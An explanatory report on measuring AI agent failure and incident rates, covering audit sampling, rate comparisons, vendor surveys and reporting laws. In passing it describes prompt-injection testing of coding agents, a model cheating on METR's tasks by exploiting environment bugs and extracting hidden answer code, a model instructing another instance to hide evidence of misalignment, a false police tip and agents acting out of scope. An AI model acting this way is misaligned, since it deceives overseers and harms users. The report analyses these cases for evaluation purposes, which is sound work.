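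In the example log, the gate blocked 240 of 8,000 actions and allowed 7,760. The earlier audit covered all 8,000, but suppose the operator can label only 1,000. It labels all 240 blocked actions and finds that 40 were blocked correctly. It then labels a random 760 of the allowed actions and finds one that was out of scope. Scaling that one miss up to all the allowed actions gives 1 × 7,760 / 760, or about 10 missed actions. The estimated catch rate is then 40 out of 50, or 80%.

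Both estimates happen to match the full audit, but they rest on a single missed action. The 95% interval for the number of missed actions runs from 1 to about 55, so the catch rate could be anywhere from 42% to 98%. An operator who published only the 80% figure would not show readers this uncertainty.

Sampling more heavily where misses are likely makes better use of the labels. The published rates for Anthropic's two-stage classifier suggest that misses are more common among actions that the first stage flags and the second releases than among those the first stage lets through. In the example with 100,000 actions, 100 of them dangerous, the second stage would release about 10 dangerous actions among roughly 8,100 releases. The first stage would let through about 7 among about 91,400.

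An auditor who labelled 2,000 of the 8,100 released actions would expect to find two or three misses. Spreading the same number of labels over all the allowed actions would probably turn up none. The auditor still needs some labels from the larger group, and has to scale up the count from each group separately. Otherwise the heavily sampled group would make misses look far more common than they are.

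In test environments, developers can also run an agent under conditions that make failures more frequent. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) does this and then uses the results to estimate the failure rate under normal conditions. With 1,024 labelled runs, it estimated rates as low as a few in 100,000, whereas labelling the same number of ordinary runs found no failures for most of the models and tasks. The estimates could be far too low or too high when the failures under the altered conditions differed from those that occur normally.

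## Comparing two agents or two operators

Even a corrected rate with a sound interval can mislead when compared with another agent's rate. Suppose one shop reports wrong refunds in 1% of its answered conversations and a rival reports 3%. The rival's agent may be worse, but it may handle more complicated orders, or the rival may check more of its refunds.

### What has to match

Two rates are comparable if they use the same event definition, detector and denominator, and if the following four things also match or someone has adjusted for the differences.

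- The difficulty of the work. Refunding one kettle is easier than refunding part of an order that came in four parcels.
- The authority granted. An agent that may refund $500 can make bigger mistakes than one limited to $50.
- Human supervision. If staff read every reply before it goes out, they will correct some errors before anyone counts them.
- The duty to report. A company that has to disclose every incident will usually have a longer public list than one that chooses what to publish.

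Operators with complete logs can often fix a mismatch in definitions or denominators by recounting, and they can run the same detector over both sets of traces. Recounting doesn't help with differences in the agents' work, authority or supervision, because these change what the agents do and what happens as a result.

### Task mix

Differences in task difficulty can reverse a comparison. Suppose agents A and B each handle 10,000 refund sessions, and their operators use the same definition of failure and the same auditors.

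| Sessions | Agent A: failures | Agent B: failures |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | 90 of 9,000 (1%) | 10 of 2,000 (0.5%) |
| Hard | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 640 of 8,000 (8%) |
| All | 190 of 10,000 (1.9%) | 650 of 10,000 (6.5%) |

B fails less often than A on both routine and hard sessions, yet its overall failure rate is more than three times as high because hard sessions make up 80% of B's work and only 10% of A's. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

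The usual remedy is standardisation, which applies each agent's own failure rates to the same mix of work:

standardised rate = Σ w(k) × r(k)

Here r(k) is the agent's failure rate on sessions of kind k, and w(k) is the share of that kind in the chosen mix. If half the sessions are routine and half are hard, A's failure rate is 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 10% = 5.5%, and B's is 0.5 × 0.5% + 0.5 × 8% = 4.25%.

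Using A's actual mix instead of an equal one would give rates of 1.9% for A and 1.25% for B. Using B's would give 8.2% and 6.5%. B has the lower rate with any mix because it is better on both kinds of session, but the size of its lead depends on the mix.

If each agent is better at one type of session, the mix of sessions can determine which has the lower overall failure rate. Suppose B failed in 2% of routine sessions instead of 0.5%. B would still have the lower rate on an equal mix (5%, against 5.5% for A), but it would have the higher rate on A's mix (2.6%, against 1.9% for A). The two agents would tie if a third of the sessions were hard. A buyer should therefore weight the rates by its own mix of requests, and a vendor that publishes a standardised rate should also publish the rate for each type of session.

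Operators also have to decide which sessions count as hard before the agent starts work. If they label sessions by the number of tool calls, a simple refund counts as hard when the agent takes 40 calls to handle it. The agent's failures on simple requests then appear in the hard category, where people expect failures. Labels based on the customer's order avoid this problem.

Even with good labels, orders in the same category can still differ. One operator's hard orders may be harder than another's. Similarly, the undisclosed coding agents did better than human developers overall, but worse when the researchers compared pull requests within the same project.

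Standardisation doesn't remove random error either. A's 10% failure rate on hard sessions comes from only 1,000 sessions. If sessions are independent, the 95% interval for B's lead on hard sessions runs from almost zero to about 4 percentage points. On the equal mix, B's lead is 1.25 points, with an interval of about 0.3 to 2.2 points. A buyer who cared mainly about hard orders would have only weak grounds for switching agents based on this month of data.

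### Sessions that someone has already flagged

When Anthropic made automatic approval the default for many Claude Code users in August 2026, it also compared sessions from live use. It used sessions from May and June that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, all from accounts that had opted in to data use. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant production-level harm, such as deleting rows from a live database.

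Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of at least that severity that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automatic approval. Anthropic found a gap at every severity level it tested and presents the result as evidence that automatic approval leads to fewer harmful actions.

Both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the pipeline flagged. The invented example below has 100,000 sessions in each mode and the same amount of harm in both.

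| | Manual approval | Automatic approval |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, with serious unrequested harm | 30 | 30 |
| Flagged, without it | 446 | 1,220 |
| All flagged sessions | 476 | 1,250 |
| Share of flagged sessions with serious harm | 6.3% | 2.4% |

The example produces Anthropic's two percentages even though the modes are equally safe, because the pipeline raises more false alarms about automatic sessions. This could happen in practice, since automatic approval lets Claude work longer without stopping, and a longer session contains more actions that might trigger a flag.

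Converting the published shares to rates per session would require multiplying each by the share of that mode's sessions that the pipeline flagged, which Anthropic doesn't give. If the pipeline catches the same proportion of harmful sessions in both modes, automatic approval has the lower rate as long as the pipeline flags automatic sessions less than 2.6 times as often as manual ones (6.3 divided by 2.4). That margin is fairly large, so Anthropic's conclusion may well be right. If the pipeline flags automatic sessions less often than manual ones, the true gap is wider than the published one.

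The pipeline may also miss more harm in one mode than in the other. Checking this would require reviewing a large random sample of unflagged sessions from each mode.

Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have done different work. If many developers switch to manual review for live infrastructure, as the Gusto engineer does, manual sessions will have more opportunities to damage live systems, regardless of which approval method is safer. Comparing only sessions that involve the same kind of work would reduce this problem, and assigning the mode at random would largely remove it.

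### Claude Code and Codex in a commissioned test

In a controlled test, the researchers choose the work, so they can give both agents the same cases. Anthropic commissioned such a test from Trajectory Labs and published the results in the same August post. The test measured resistance to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in material it reads.

Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios, did not share them with Anthropic, and ran each one 10 times, for 720 attempts. None succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in Claude Code with automatic approval. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review, a similar feature, 42 of 720 attempts (5.83%) succeeded.

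Repeated runs of the same scenario add less evidence than new scenarios would, as with the 52 cases used to test Anthropic's classifier. The rule of three would put the upper bound for each Claude model at about 0.4% if all 720 attempts were independent, but at about 4% if the scenario entirely determined the outcome, because there would then be only 72 independent cases.

The same uncertainty affects the figure for Codex. Its 42 failures could come from 42 scenarios that each worked once, or from as few as five that worked nearly every time. In the most concentrated case, the comparison would rest on five scenarios in which Codex failed and Claude Code didn't. Two equally vulnerable products would produce a split that uneven about 6% of the time. A count of the scenarios that worked at least once would show which case is closer to the truth.

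Trajectory Labs built one browser connection and used it with both products so that they had the same tools. This removed a difference that could have distorted the result, but it also left out the safeguards that OpenAI and Anthropic build into their own browser extensions, which customers may have. Anthropic therefore advises readers to treat the results as a measurement of the underlying model and not of every safeguard in a real deployment.

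That advice fits the results without automatic approval. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded with each product's approval system on and off.

| | Approval system off | Approval system on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, latest models | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The Claude models resisted almost every attack without help, so automatic approval had very few left to stop. In Codex, Auto-review cut the attacks' success rate by more than two thirds. The test therefore supports the claim that these Claude models resist planted instructions better than GPT-5.6 Sol does. It can't show that Anthropic's approval system is better than OpenAI's, because very different numbers of attacks got past the models and reached the two systems.

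The 5.83% also depends on the task mix, because the OpenAI model did worse on tasks that required it to work from browser screenshots than on tasks where tools returned text. Trajectory Labs had also tuned the scenarios against an older Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.7. If attacks carry over best to related models, this made the test harder for Claude. But Anthropic may also have fixed the weaknesses of Opus 4.7 in its successors, which would have had the opposite effect.

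The result also applies to the particular software versions Trajectory Labs tested, which were the latest public releases on 17 July. By the time Anthropic published the figures on 7 August, OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review, and Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote that this could change the results. Anyone quoting the 5.83% should therefore name the version, 0.144.5, and not present the figure as the current rate for Codex.

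Anthropic paid for the test and had an interest in its outcome, though it disclosed the versions, the shared tools and the number of runs. The comparison also doesn't cover harmless tasks. An agent that refused to act on anything it read would have scored 0%, so a buyer would want to know how often each product completed such tasks under the same settings.

### Surveys of companies that run agents

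Few operators publish incident rates, so press reports often rely on surveys. Six surveys published in 2026 have headline figures between 50% and 98%.

The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, ran a survey for the security company Token Security. Five days earlier, it had announced another, for a company called Zenity, in *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026). The security company Cequence commissioned a survey from the research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA). Salt Security's *AI and API Security Trends 2026 (H2)* (2026) reports its own survey. Harris Poll surveyed chief information officers (CIOs) for Dataiku, which sells software for managing AI. Economist Enterprise's *AI agents are breaking things and organisations know it* (2026) describes a survey supported by Rubrik, a data security company.

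| Sponsor | What respondents reported | Share | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token Security | An "AI agent-related" incident in the past 12 months | 65% | 418 IT and security professionals |
| Zenity | A security incident involving an agent in the past year | 47% | 445 IT and security professionals |
| Cequence | An agent acting outside its intended scope or authorised access | 65% | 202 IT and security leaders at organisations with 1,000 or more employees |
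| Salt Security | An action the organisation "did not intend, expect, or explicitly authorize", confirmed or suspected, in the past 12 months | 49.8% | More than 380 security and technology professionals |
| Dataiku | An agent that broke company rules and affected the business or its customers | 53% in the UK, 31% overall | 685 CIOs in eight countries |
| Rubrik | A "disruptive agent-related incident" | 98% | More than 800 business decision-makers |

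The two 65% results measure different things, so they don't confirm each other. In the Token Security survey, every reported incident had a material business impact. EMA's 65% includes near misses. According to TechInformed, 29% of EMA's respondents reported a measurable impact, 36% caught the problem before it had one, just over a third knew of no such action and 1% were unsure. Counting only events with an impact therefore gives 65% for Token Security and 29% for EMA.

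The 29.2% of companies that saw a measurable impact from agents acting out of scope is a share of all respondents. Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* gives near misses as 35.6% of respondents, and the two figures add up to the full 65%. About 45% of the affected companies therefore saw an impact. *Agents Without Guardrails*, a blog post by Cequence's head of marketing (Dasher, 2026), describes the split the same way. IT Brew's *Most organizations have agents acting outside of intended scope* mistakenly reports the 29.2% as a share of the affected companies, which would be only 19% of all respondents.

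Gulf News' *Rapid rogue AI containment remains a challenge* reports that Dataiku surveyed CIOs about agents that violated "business intent, policy or expectations" while working within their technical limits. Across all countries, 48% had caught such a case before it had an impact and 31% had seen one with an impact. The 31% is close to EMA's 29%. Including near misses raises Dataiku's figure to 79%, and it also more than doubles EMA's.

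The UK figure of 53% counts only cases with an impact and is 22 points above the comparable overall average of 31%. Both figures come from Wprost's *AI-Agent sprawl*, a Polish news report. UK agents may cause more damage, or UK CIOs may be more willing to admit it. Chance could also explain part of the gap. Dataiku's *The 7 Career-Making AI Decisions for CIOs in 2026* describes an earlier poll in which only 75 of 600 interviews were in the UK. With 75 respondents, a result of 53% would have a 95% interval of about 42% to 64%. Even the lower end is above 31%, so a real difference is likely, though its size is uncertain.

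Cawley (2026) presents a share of CIOs as a share of firms in the headline *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue*. The earlier poll covered only companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million or the regional equivalent. If the later poll used a similar rule, the 53% doesn't describe UK firms in general.

Salt Security's question is unusually broad because it covers any unexpected action, even a harmless or helpful one, and respondents could answer yes if they only suspected one. The company's web page nevertheless summarizes the result as "50% of organizations have had an AI do something they did not authorize". On a separate question, about unapproved or badly configured servers that connect agents to tools, Salt Security reported that 32.9% had found one and 54.3% had found or suspected one. If the same proportion of yes answers about agents were based only on suspicion,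 the confirmed share would be about 30% instead of 49.8%.

The choice of respondents also affects the results. ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own* reports that 86% of the organisations in Salt Security's survey used at least one agent. The other 14% could hardly report misbehaviour by their own agents, so the share of agent users reporting it may be nearer 58%. EMA accepted organisations that were only evaluating agents, whereas everyone in the Economist Enterprise survey already ran them in live systems. That makes the 98% figure easier to believe, although "disruptive" could mean a brief delay or a serious data leak.

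One survey can also produce very different headlines depending on how respondents who don't know are counted. In the Zenity survey, 53% of organisations had seen agents exceed their intended permissions, while only 8% said their agents never did so. Zenity's chief executive used the 8% to claim that such violations are routine for nine in ten organisations. But the remaining 39% gave neither answer, and many of them may not have known. Only 16% of respondents were highly confident that they could detect threats specific to agents.

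All six surveys count organisations or their representatives, so their results can't be converted into a rate per session or per agent. Organisations with more agents are more likely to have had an incident. Suppose each agent has a 2% chance of an incident in a year, independently of the others. An organisation with five agents would have a 10% chance of at least one incident, and an organisation with 50 agents a 64% chance. Wprost reports that two thirds of the CIOs in Dataiku's survey estimated that their company ran more than 50 agents, so 65% of organisations could have had an incident even if each agent very rarely causes one.

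Every survey counts only the incidents its respondents know about, and companies that watch their agents closely will know about more of them. EMA found that 46% of respondents couldn't easily produce a complete record of one agent's actions over the previous 30 days. Those companies may have answered "none known" because they had no way of finding out. A company that improves its logging could therefore start reporting incidents without any change in its agents.

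Every sponsor also has a product to sell to worried companies. Token Security and Zenity paid for their surveys and helped write the questions. This doesn't make the answers false, but it gives the sponsors a reason to prefer a broad word such as "incident" and to lead with the highest figure. The surveys are good evidence that companies commonly notice agents doing things the companies didn't want, but poor evidence for comparing the safety of agents across countries, products or years.

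### California's disengagement reports

Compulsory reporting avoids one weakness of surveys, which is that companies can choose whether to take part. Under California rules that took effect in 2014, companies testing self-driving cars on public roads had to report their disengagements and miles driven to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles every year.

A disengagement was a switch out of self-driving mode, made either because the technology had detected a failure or because safe operation required the test driver to take over immediately. A driver who took over at the end of a trip didn't have to report it. Newspapers used miles per disengagement to rank companies.

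Companies interpreted the second reason differently because they had to judge whether safety had required the driver to act. Google's cars switched out of self-driving mode many thousands of times a year, mostly for routine reasons, but its first report, which covered September 2014 to November 2015, listed only 341 disengagements in about 424,000 miles. To help decide which takeovers to report, Google simulated what the car would have done if the driver had left it alone. Apple originally reported takeovers much more broadly. In 2018 it switched to "important" disengagements, those that might have led to a safety problem or a traffic violation, so its figures from before and after the switch aren't comparable.

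By 2020, Waymo (the successor to Google's project) and its competitor Cruise were publicly criticising the measure. A car on a quiet suburban road needs less help than one in the centre of San Francisco, so a company could improve its figure by choosing easier routes. A cautious driver takes over sooner, which makes the car look worse. Companies that want a good ranking also have a reason to discourage takeovers, which could make testing more dangerous.

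There is still a case for the reports, because they gave the public regular information that some companies would otherwise have kept private, along with the mileage needed to calculate a rate. They could also show one company's progress, provided that its definition, routes and instructions to drivers stayed the same. They were a weak basis for ranking companies against each other, because requiring companies to report didn't make the events or the driving conditions alike.

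An operator that ranks its AI customer-service agents by how rarely they hand conversations over to staff will favour agents that keep trying after they should have stopped.

### Repeated runs on identical tasks

Researchers can match the tasks, tools and supervision by taking agents out of live use and running them on the same tasks several times. Running each task only once can leave it unclear which agent is better. Salman, Halgamuge and Susnjak (2026), in *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems*, gave 100 prompts to two agent systems, OpenClaw and NanoBot. OpenClaw completed 31% of the tasks in full and NanoBot 25%. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −3 to 15 percentage points, so either system could be better. If the gap stayed at six points, they would need roughly 225 prompts for the interval to exclude zero.

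The researchers' more detailed records cover 23 of the prompts. On those, both systems fully completed 26%, but NanoBot at least partly completed 43% and OpenClaw only 26%. Counting partial success would change a tie into a clear lead for NanoBot. Some outcome labels differed between the main results and the detailed records, and the main results lack complete information on versions and model settings. Using identical prompts didn't guarantee that the researchers could trace each result to the run that produced it.

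Salman and colleagues use the word "reliability" only for repeated attempts under fixed conditions. Rabanser and colleagues based their study of 15 models on such attempts. They took four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and measured them with twelve metrics.

- Consistency is whether the agent gets the same result, takes similar steps and uses similar resources when it repeats a task.
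- Robustness is whether it still succeeds when a tool fails, a data format changes or someone rewords the request.
- Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches how often it succeeds.
- Safety, in their narrow sense, is how often the agent breaks a rule and how serious the consequences are.

One measure of how consistent an agent's results are is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of successful runs on each task. An agent that always succeeds on half the tasks and always fails on the other half scores 1, while an agent that succeeds on half its runs of every task scores 0. Both have an accuracy of 50%, but an operator could give staff the tasks that the first agent fails and would not know when to step in for the second.

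The score falls quickly as results become less regular. An agent that succeeds on four runs out of five on every task scores only 0.36. The score also depends on the number of runs, because chance results can look consistent when there are only a few. With five runs per task, an agent whose every result was a coin toss would score about 0.2 on average instead of 0. Consistency scores from two tests are therefore comparable only if both tests used the same number of runs.

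Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness as a ratio. For tool failures, for example, they divide an agent's accuracy with deliberately introduced faults by its accuracy without them, and cap the result at 1. An agent that falls from 90% to 81% scores 0.90, while one that falls from 40% to 38% scores 0.95. The less accurate agent scores higher because the metric measures only the relative change in accuracy. The researchers intended to separate robustness from accuracy, but this means that a buyer needs to see both.

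For predictability, the agent reports its confidence in each result as a number c between 0 and 1, and the result y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The main score is 1 minus the average of (c − y)². When a task fails, the squared error is 0.81 if the agent reported 90% confidence and 0.36 if it reported 60%, so the score rewards an agent for reporting lower confidence when it is likely to be wrong.

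The safety score is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity of those violations. A model judges whether a violation occurred, and the severity weights are 0.25, 0.5 and 1. An agent with moderate violations (weight 0.5) in 10% of its tasks scores 0.95, and so does one with severe violations (weight 1) in 5%. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score, which averages the other three dimensions, because a good average could hide a rare catastrophe. The safety score can hide one too, as the equal scores show, so frequency and severity should be reported separately.

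Rabanser and colleagues' main result is that reliability improved much less than accuracy did. Across models released over 24 months, the overall reliability score rose only slightly. The leading developers' models had similar scores, which suggests an industry-wide problem. The researchers single out consistency and predictability as the areas that most need work.

The finding depends partly on how Rabanser and colleagues combine the metrics. They give equal weight to consistency, robustness and predictability, and a third of the consistency score reflects whether the agent takes similar steps each time. That may matter to an auditor, but probably not to a customer who gets the correct refund either way. They accept that other uses may need other weights. The finding also comes from tests of 15 models, and newer ones could differ.

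Repeated testing makes the comparison fairer but loses much of what makes live figures useful. As with any benchmark, the tasks may not match a particular shop's orders. Rabanser and colleagues chose which faults to introduce and excluded deliberate attacks, while live systems also fail in ways that nobody thought to test. The tests also leave out real customers, who may wait, give up or return the next day, and staff who quietly correct mistakes. A test can show how an agent responds to a given fault, but not how often that fault will occur in service.

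An operator can test agents under conditions closer to live use by replaying old requests from its own log in an isolated copy of its systems, so that each agent gets the operator's real mix of work. This works well for requests that need no further conversation. In a longer exchange, an agent may ask a question that the original agent never asked, and someone has to invent the customer's answer.

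If both agents are safe enough to deploy, the operator can instead assign each new live request to one of them at random. Over enough requests, this gives both agents a similar mix of customers, orders and busy days, and also evens out differences that nobody has recorded. The operator still has to give both agents the same permissions and supervision, and hide from auditors which agent handled each case.

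With standardised failure rates of 5.5% and 4.25%, agents A and B would each need about 4,650 sessions to give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The shop in the example log could collect those in about a month. A difference in serious incidents would take far longer to detect. An operator can make this kind of comparison only between agents it runs.

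## Writing and checking a reliability claim

A buyer who can't test an agent has to rely on what its operator publishes. From the example log, an operator could publish either of these summaries of the same month:

- "Our agent resolved 73% of the conversations it answered. Only 0.5% of its tool calls failed, and 99.94% of conversations were free of known customer harm."
- "Customers confirmed a solution in only 33% of the conversations our agent answered. 4.3% of them contained an error, and the agent carried out 10 unauthorised actions."

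Every number in both is correct.

| Favourable | Unfavourable | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| 73% resolved | 33% confirmed | Whether a customer who leaves silently counts as a success |
| 0.5% of calls failed | 4.3% of conversations with an error | The denominator, which takes 0.5% to 3.3%, and the 90 wrong refunds from the audit, which take 3.3% to 4.3% |
| 99.94% free of known harm | 10 unauthorised actions | The event (harm or lack of authority), the detector (monitoring or a full review), and the use of a percentage or a plain count |

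Much of the contrast in the last row, which seems the sharpest, comes from the wording. If the 10 actions occurred in 10 different conversations, 99.89% of conversations had none, which is hardly different from 99.94%.

The 99.94% is also the weakest number in either summary, because it is based only on the five harmed customers that monitoring found. If all 90 wrong refunds in the audit cost a customer money, the harm-free share would be 99% at most. Without the word "known", the favourable summary would include a claim the operator hasn't checked.

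### Recounting before publication

An operator can make its figures harder to bend by working in this order:

1. Write down the event, detector, denominator, period and population, with a date, before counting anything. For the refund agent, this includes rules for silent customers, retries and wrong refunds that raise no error code.
2. Count under those definitions.
3. Recount under the main rival definitions, such as a competitor's, a sceptical customer's and the operator's own previous one.
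4. Publish the headline with the lowest and highest results beside it, and name the choice behind each.
5. When a definition changes, recount earlier periods in the new way.

The first step stops an operator from trying several definitions and keeping the best result. But an operator usually knows from earlier months which definition will favor it, so the recount is also needed to show readers how much the choice of definition affected the result.

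Five choices with two options each would give 32 versions of a single figure, too many to publish. An operator only needs to publish the versions that could change a reader's decision. In the example log, the rule for silence changes the resolution rate by 40 percentage points, so both results belong in the summary. Dividing confirmed solutions by opened conversations instead of answered ones lowers the rate only from 33% to 30%, so a footnote is enough.

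The range from 33% to 73% comes from disagreement about what counts as success, not from sampling error, so collecting more conversations won't narrow it. The auditor's check of 200 silent cases gives a success rate of about 63%, with a 95% interval of roughly 61% to 66%. A larger audit would narrow that interval, but someone who counts only confirmed solutions would still report 33%.

### METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

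In June, METR (2026) published a recount of this kind for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using figures from a test rather than live use. The figures estimate the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. Task length here means the time a human would need, not how long the model can keep running (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR used over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

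The model often cheated. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The estimate therefore depends on how METR scores those attempts.

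| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Dropped from the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR considers none of these numbers a robust measurement. The highest is far outside the range in which METR's tasks give reliable results. Dropping the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the middle interval is so wide.

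The interval for the standard rule ends at 40 hours, below both of the other estimates. A reader who saw only "11.3 hours, 5 to 40" would not know that another scoring rule gives a result more than 20 times as high.

For someone who wants tasks done without cheating, a run that ends in cheating is a failure, so 11.3 hours is the most relevant estimate. It may understate what the model can do, since the model might have been able to solve some of those tasks properly. Counting the cheating attempts as successes, however, credits the model with work it didn't do. METR relied on other evidence, including benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, to conclude that the model was not significantly more capable than the best existing models.

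Silent customers raise the same problem in the example log. An operator could count them as successes, count them as failures, or drop them. Dropping them leaves 3,000 confirmed solutions in 5,400 conversations, or 56%, but it still assumes that the agent solved the problem as often for silent customers as for the rest. The audit suggests that the agent solved it for 75% of silent customers, so the assumption is wrong here.

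### Restating a series: runway incursions

Aviation has a well-documented example of a changed definition. A runway incursion is, roughly, an aircraft, vehicle or person on a runway without authorisation. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) used to count these events only if they involved a potential conflict with an aircraft, and recorded the others as "surface incidents". According to the FAA's *Annual Runway Safety Report 2009* (2009), the agency switched to the international definition, which covers any incorrect presence on the runway, at the start of its 2008 fiscal year on 1 October 2007.

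The switch was made for a good reason. At least 20 definitions existed before November 2005, and a shared one makes it possible to find common causes across countries (FAA, 2008). But it also raised the count. The FAA recorded 712 runway incursions in the first three quarters of fiscal 2008, compared with 275 in the same period a year earlier. *Aviation Safety*, Dillingham's (2008) testimony to Congress for the Government Accountability Office, also gives the 2008 count under the old definition, which was 293. The real increase was therefore 7%, although comparing the two published counts would give 159%.

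| Fiscal year | Old definition | New definition |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 327 | 779 (estimate) |
| 2006 | 330 | 816 (estimate) |
| 2007 | 370 | 892 (estimate) |
| 2008, first three quarters | 293 | 712 |
| 2008, full year | Not given | 1,009 |

The restated figures let the FAA compare 1,009 with 892 and report a 13% increase for the full year. The figures for 2005 to 2007 are estimates, because the agency had to reclassify events it had recorded under the old rules. The new count is 2.4 to 2.5 times the old one in every row that has both. This steady ratio is reassuring, but it may partly reflect how the FAA made its estimates.

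The change didn't affect the count of serious incursions, in which aircraft narrowly avoided a collision. There were 24 in fiscal 2007 and 25 in fiscal 2008, and readers could compare those two figures directly. An operator that broadens its definition of an anomaly can also keep one count comparable by leaving its definition of confirmed harm unchanged.

A total that mixes definitions is harder to correct. Dillingham's testimony ranks airports by their incursions since fiscal 2001. According to a note, the totals use the old definition through 2007 and the new one for 2008. An airport with many minor events in 2008 therefore ranks higher than it would if the old definition had been used for every year.

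An operator can restate an agent's past figures under a new definition only if it still has the traces. The FAA's restated series starts in fiscal 2005, and Intercom's for Fin starts in October 2025. If an operator keeps only monthly totals, or has to delete customers' conversations for privacy reasons, it can count under both the old and new definitions for a few months and publish both results.

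### Events that the law requires companies to report

Operators choose most of their own definitions, but some laws set a threshold for events that a company must report to the authorities. Three of these laws differ mainly in whom they cover and how much harm an event must involve.

The EU AI Act's threshold is the lowest. Its definition of a serious incident, which *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* quotes in full, covers a malfunction that leads directly or indirectly to a single death or to serious harm to one person's health. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) reports that the European Commission's draft guidance would count a temporary impairment of a body function, or a condition that requires a hospital stay, as serious harm.

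California's SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury,
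- harm from a catastrophic risk,
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury, and
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

A risk is catastrophic if one incident could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have helped someone make or release a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evaded its developer's or user's control.

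The final text of New York's RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses nearly the same definitions but gives developers less time.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Developers of frontier models | Developers of frontier models |
| Threshold | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment | The four kinds of critical safety incident | The same four kinds |
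| Deadline | 15 days, or two days in some cases | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours for the same imminent risks |
| Status in October 2026 | High-risk rules postponed to December 2027 or later | In force since 1 January 2026 | Starts on 1 January 2027 |

Bluenote Logic's *Reporting of serious incidents* lists the EU deadlines. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident, while New York's 72 hours can begin as soon as the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that one has occurred. A developer that strongly suspects an incident may therefore have to report it in New York before confirming it.

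All three laws have changed recently or are still being phased in. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives the start date for SB 53. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) lists the reporting duty as effective from January 2027.

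The EU's position is less clear. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* (2026) links serious-incident reporting to this grace period, so the duty probably has little practical effect for those systems until December 2027. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents "without undue delay".

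### Why many anomalies can produce no report

In the example month, the refund agent's log records 450 flagged conversations, 50 confirmed problems, 10 unauthorised actions and five harmed customers. The shop probably wouldn't have to report any of these under any of the three laws, because it doesn't develop a frontier model and refunds aren't among the high-risk uses that the National Law Review lists, such as employment, credit assessment and law enforcement.

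The harm is also far below the $1 billion threshold in the American laws. A $10 mistake would have to affect more than 100 million customers to exceed it, and even then the incident would need to involve one of the listed kinds of conduct.

Much stranger behaviour can also fall below the threshold. Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder, but nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone died or was injured as a result. The tip therefore probably doesn't meet any of California's first three definitions, although most operators would want to count it.

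The fourth definition is harder to apply because it doesn't require harm. METR reports that the incidents OpenAI shared with it included a model's attempts to instruct another instance of itself to hide evidence of misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what its developer intended). These attempts resemble deception aimed at the developer's monitoring. Whether OpenAI had to report them depends on whether they showed a "materially increased catastrophic risk", and SB 53 sets no numerical threshold for that. Outsiders may never find out how OpenAI decided, because California exempts these reports from its public records law.

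High thresholds are practical because if every anomaly were reportable, one small shop would send the state 450 reports a month, and officials might overlook the serious ones. But minor events can give early warning. A human factors expert told Dillingham's office that serious incursions are only the "tip of the iceberg" and that less serious ones can lead to them. The FAA broadened its definition partly to collect more of these events, whereas the two American AI laws require reports only of extreme cases.

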